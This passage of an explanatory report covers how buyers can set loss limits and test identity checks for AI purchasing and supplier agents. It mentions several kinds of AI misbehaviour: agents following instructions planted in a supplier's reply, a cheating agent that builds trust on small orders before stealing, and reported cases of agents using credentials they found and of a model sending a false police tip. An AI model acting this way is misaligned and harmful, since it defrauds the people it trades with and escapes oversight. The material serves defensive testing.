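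Forgetting factors give dishonest suppliers a slower way to escape a bad record. With a factor of 0.9, a fraud has less than a tenth of its original weight after 22 further orders. If every other order went well, the estimate is then 0.908, compared with 0.917 without the fraud. Those 22 orders could be small ones, such as single boxes of cables. Theft and deliberate deception should therefore stay in the principal's record at full weight, whatever happens to the agent or its model, until somebody has investigated and a person at the buyer decides to remove them.

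## Setting limits on an interaction and testing the checks

Once a buyer has a supplier's credentials and a record of its conduct, it has to decide how much to risk on the next order. Combining everything into one score can hide a failed check. Suppose a system rates identity, permission and reputation from 0 to 1 and accepts any agent with an average above 0.6. An impostor scores 0 for identity, but it scores 1 for permission by presenting a copied one and 0.98 for reputation by using another supplier's name. Its average is (0 + 1 + 0.98) / 3, or 0.66, so the system accepts it.

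### Which evidence comes first

The purchasing agent should check the supplier's agent's identity and permissions first, and consult its record of past behaviour only if both checks pass. Without proof of identity, the record may describe a different agent. Even an agent with a good record may lack the authority to offer a price, in which case the supplier may refuse to honour it. If both checks pass, the purchasing agent should use the record to set a limit on how much the buyer can risk, which may be zero.

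*The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop commentary, similarly recommends that US agencies deny any request outside an agent's role, and reduce or revoke the agent's privileges if its behaviour changes materially. Under guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), developers should keep a trusted registry of agents and deny access to any identity or key outside it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a page by the vendor Permit.io.

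A failed check ends the current request, but the supplier can renew an expired credential and try again. The buyer shouldn't enter the failure in the supplier's record of conduct, because a rival could then ruin that record by posing as the supplier and failing a few checks. If a check gives no result because the issuer's server is down, the buyer can still ask about prices but should hold payment until the supplier passes the check.

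### The loss limit

Let p be the probability that an order goes well, g the buyer's gain if it does, and L the buyer's loss if it doesn't. For an order of memory modules, g might be the $50 that the buyer saves compared with its usual supplier, and L the money it has paid and can't recover. On average, the buyer gains p·g and loses (1 − p)·L. A risk-neutral buyer, meaning one that cares only about the average result, accepts when p·g is at least (1 − p)·L, which gives

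L ≤ g · p / (1 − p).

For a supplier with 48 good orders and 2 bad ones, the beta estimate of p is 49/52, so p / (1 − p) is 49/3 and the limit is $50 × 49/3, or about $817. With r successes, s failures and a uniform prior, the limit is g·(r + 1) / (s + 1), where g is $50 in this example.

Fifty orders is a small sample, so the true p may be lower than 49/52. A cautious buyer can instead use a value that the true p exceeds with 95% probability. For this record, that value is 0.88, which reduces the limit to $50 × 0.88/0.12, or about $367.

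| Record | Beta estimate | Limit for a $50 gain | Cautious p | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 0.5 | $50 | 0.05 | $3 |
| 5 successes, 0 failures | 0.857 | $300 | 0.61 | $78 |
| 48 successes, 2 failures | 0.942 | $817 | 0.88 | $367 |
| 299 successes, 0 failures | 0.997 | $15,000 | 0.99 | $4,950 |

A buyer that always applied the cautious limit would never try a new supplier. It could set aside a small sum, such as $200 a month, for first orders and treat any losses as the cost of finding good suppliers.

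Reducing the possible loss is often quicker than waiting for a better record. Doubling the $817 limit would take 49 more orders without a failure, whereas paying half the price after delivery halves the loss immediately. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, than for reversible ones. A right to return the goods lowers L in the formula.

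### Where the formula fails

The formula sets no upper limit on order size when the gain grows in proportion to the price. If the supplier is always 10% cheaper and the buyer always pays in advance, the price cancels out and the buyer should accept whenever p is above 0.9. An estimate of 0.942 would then justify an order of $500, $20,000 or $2 million. Few companies are risk-neutral about losing $2 million, so a buyer also needs a fixed cap on the total amount it has at risk with each supplier across all orders in progress.

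A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the same p at every price. An agent that behaves well only while stakes are low can make p as high as it likes. With a $50 gain, each successful order raises the limit by $50 as long as there are no failures. A cheat that wants to steal $20,000 can therefore work out that it needs 399 honest orders first. Using the cautious value of p raises this to about 1,200 but doesn't prevent the theft.

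Counting small and large orders separately helps, but holding back payment is better protection because it leaves the supplier little to steal and doesn't depend on predicting when the supplier will cheat.

### One supplier at three stakes

The purchasing agent first asks the supplier for the price of four servers. It makes no payment or commitment at this stage, so the loss formula is of little use here. The risks are that the agent reveals its budget or follows an instruction planted in the reply. It should therefore send only the server model and quantity, and have no access to competing quotes or payments while it reads the reply. It needs to verify that it has reached supplier.example, but it doesn't yet need proof that the sales agent is authorized to offer the quoted price.

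After 50 small orders with the supplier, 48 of which went well, the buyer wants $500 of memory modules that would cost $50 more elsewhere. The supplier's agent passes the credential checks and provides an offer signed by the company. The ordinary limit of $817 would allow the buyer to pay in full in advance, but the cautious limit of $367 would not. The purchasing agent therefore offers $250 now and $250 after delivery. The possible loss is then $300, including $50 of staff time to sort out a failed order. This is below the cautious limit, so the agent can go ahead without asking anybody.

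Paying by card may reduce the loss further. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. A company should check that its business card has the same protection as a consumer card.

**A $20,000 order.** The supplier then offers the four servers for $20,000 including tax and delivery, which is $1,000 less than the buyer's usual supplier charges. The buyer has no large orders to go by, so it should treat the supplier as a stranger and use a p of 1/2, which makes the limit equal to the $1,000 saving. The record of small orders would give a limit of $16,333, or $7,333 with the cautious value of p.

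The buyer can offer a $1,000 deposit and put the other $19,000 in escrow until its staff have tested the servers. It has to check the escrow service too, because a criminal might suggest one that he runs. If the supplier insists on full payment in advance, the buyer should pay the extra $1,000 to buy from its usual supplier.

| | Price enquiry | $500 order | $20,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Website certificate for the right domain | Valid credential and proof of possession | The same, plus a call to a known number to confirm the bank account |
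| Permission | The purchasing agent may make enquiries | Signed offer; budget available | Signed offer; current delegation; money reserved at the moment of payment |
| Behaviour | None needed | Record of small orders | Record of large orders, if any |
| Most the buyer may lose | No money | $367 | $1,000 |
| Human approval | No | Only for a new payee or unusual terms | Yes, for the final terms |
| Record kept | Domain, key, question and quote | Also the offer, the checks, the agent's permission and the delivery result | Also Dana's approval, the escrow terms and the staff's test results |

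The NSA advises using just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, so the company can also wait to issue the payment credential until Dana approves the $20,000 order.

### When people approve without reading

Asking a person to approve every order looks safer than any of these limits, and people like having the option. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) describes a survey by the identity vendor Okta in which only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions for them or handle routine tasks. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo an action.

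An approval is useful only if the person reads the request. If Dana gets so many requests that she clicks "allow" by reflex, the log will still record that she approved the payment. NIST points out that this undermines the accountability approval is supposed to provide.

Inaccurate automatic checks make this worse. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are fraudulent, and a check stops 99% of them and 1% of the honest ones. It will stop 99 fraudulent requests and 999 honest ones. If Dana has to review all 1,098, she will learn that approving is right 91% of the time, and may well miss the fraud.

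One remedy is to ask for approval less often. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. Dana might approve contacting three suppliers, buying four servers of one model and paying at most $20,000 to one of three listed accounts. The company's software would ask her again only if the agent proposed an action outside the plan. In a trial where AI turned contracts into rules for network access, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone required human approval only for high-risk identity changes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. The approval came after a dry run and before a controlled rollout.

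A request to a person can also be an attack. MCP lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use such a request to obtain the user's password. An approval screen should therefore never ask for a password.

A company can test Dana's approvals by adding a few fake requests to her queue, for example with one digit of the bank account number changed. The payment service must block these even if she approves them. If she approves 8 out of 20, her review catches about 60% of such errors. The company can then vary the number of requests per day to find out how many she can handle. Tomašev and colleagues call this number the span of control and expect it to differ between tasks.

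### Six tests of a deployed system

Automatic checks also need testing, because a check may exist in the design but not work on every server. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone used "negative testing", deliberately feeding their system conflicting or incomplete data. A company whose agents trade can run the following six tests with test accounts and small sums.

| Test | What to measure | Time to react | Wrongful refusals to count |
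|---|---|---|---|
| Replay an old message | Replays that cause a second payment | None allowed: the service should refuse before paying | Genuine retries after a lost connection |
| Present a withdrawn credential | Calls that succeed after withdrawal | From the withdrawal to the last successful call | Other agents that lose access |
| Copy an agent to another host | Calls that the copy completes | From the copy's first call to the block | Genuine agents that move to a new machine |
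| Request more than the parent's permission | Extra money, goods or time granted | None allowed | Requests exactly at the limit |
| Replace the model silently | Money at risk before the buyer lowers the limit | From the replacement to the lower limit | Alarms when nothing has changed |
| Insert coordinated ratings | Change in the loss limit | From the first false rating to its exclusion | Honest ratings that the filter discards |

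To test for replay attacks, the tester records a signed payment order and sends it again after a second, after an hour and after restarting the payment service. The restart matters because a service that keeps its list of used messages only in memory will lose it. An honest agent may also resend an order if its connection fails before it gets an answer. The service should recognise the order number and return the original result without paying twice.

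To measure how long a withdrawn credential keeps working, the tester withdraws a test credential and then tries it once a second through every gateway. The time from withdrawal to the last successful call is the actual delay, which the company can compare with the delay its design allows. If tokens last five minutes and a call succeeds after twenty minutes, some gateway isn't checking properly.

To test the defenses against copying, the tester copies the agent's files, including any stored keys and tokens, and starts the copy on another machine. If a chip holds the key, the copy should fail the identity check immediately. If the key is in a file, the copy will pass it, and the company has to notice that two machines are using one key. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists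 copying at scale among the reasons existing identity models don't fit agents.

**Excess permission.** If the parent may spend $15,000, a sub-agent's request for $15,000 should succeed and one for $15,001 should fail. The tester should also try a later deadline, goods that aren't on the list, and two sub-agents spending at the same moment. It also helps to put a decoy administrator's key in a file the agent can read. During the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information, so a company shouldn't assume that its agent will ignore a key it finds.

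**Model replacement.** The company replaces the model behind one of its own agents without telling the staff who monitor it. Testing a supplier's agent this way would require the supplier's help. Kantara calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities change but its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. If the buyer takes a week to notice the change and places five orders in that time, with $817 at risk on each, it has put $4,085 at risk on the basis of an outdated record.

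To test the system against coordinated ratings, the tester adds 50 invented successes to a supplier's three honest complaints in a copy of the system's data. The loss limit for a $50 gain should stay at $12.50, but it rises to $637.50 if the system counts every rating and to $25 if it counts the 50 as one report. The change in dollars is a more informative measure than the number of false ratings a filter catches, because the few that remain may be harmless or may be enough to justify a large order.

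As with clean orders, 300 blocked replays support only a claim that fewer than 1% get through. When ordinary code performs a check, varied test cases are more useful than repeated ones, since the code gives the same answer to the same input each time. If a language model makes the decision, the tester needs to vary the cases and also repeat each one.

The tester should take the times from logs that the agent can't change. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, advises companies to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and rely on the receiving system's log. It reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Companies should therefore measure detection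 and notification times separately.

### NIST's ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles for systems that manage the identities of companies' and consumers' agents. The principles draw on more than 600 responses to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The concept paper included basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents.

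Biometric Update summarises the ten tenets as a group. The table follows that summary, so each row gives a requirement that the tenets share, not a single tenet.

| Requirement | Tests that bear on it | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own accountable identity | Copying the agent | Employees who lend an agent their passwords |
| People can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Copying; then asking staff to find the responsible person from the log | A named owner who no longer supervises the agent |
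| Access is minimal | Requesting excess permission; the decoy key | A limit that was too generous from the start |
| Access is temporary and revocable | The withdrawn credential; replaying a message after its token expires | Work that the agent scheduled before the withdrawal |
| People become involved when stakes rise | Fake approval requests | Large risks that the system classes as small |
| Permission is separate from what the agent decides to try | Requesting excess permission because of a planted instruction | Harmful actions within the agent's permission |
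| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | Trying to delete a log entry after each test | Actions that no system logged |

The tests that replace the model and insert ratings don't clearly correspond to any requirement in the summary table. They check how well a buyer can predict an agent's conduct, whereas the tenets mainly concern who an agent is and what it may do. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still pay $20,000 to a correctly identified agent that cheats it.

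NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It started this work unusually early; "Normally, standards are in a much more mature place," co-author Ryan Galluzzo said at an authentication conference. The NCCoE plans to demonstrate the tenets with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with example designs. It still invites comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, under an executive order of September 2026).

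The guide may help the buyer manage its own purchasing agent before it helps with the supplier's. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the original proposal, the project didn't aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might.
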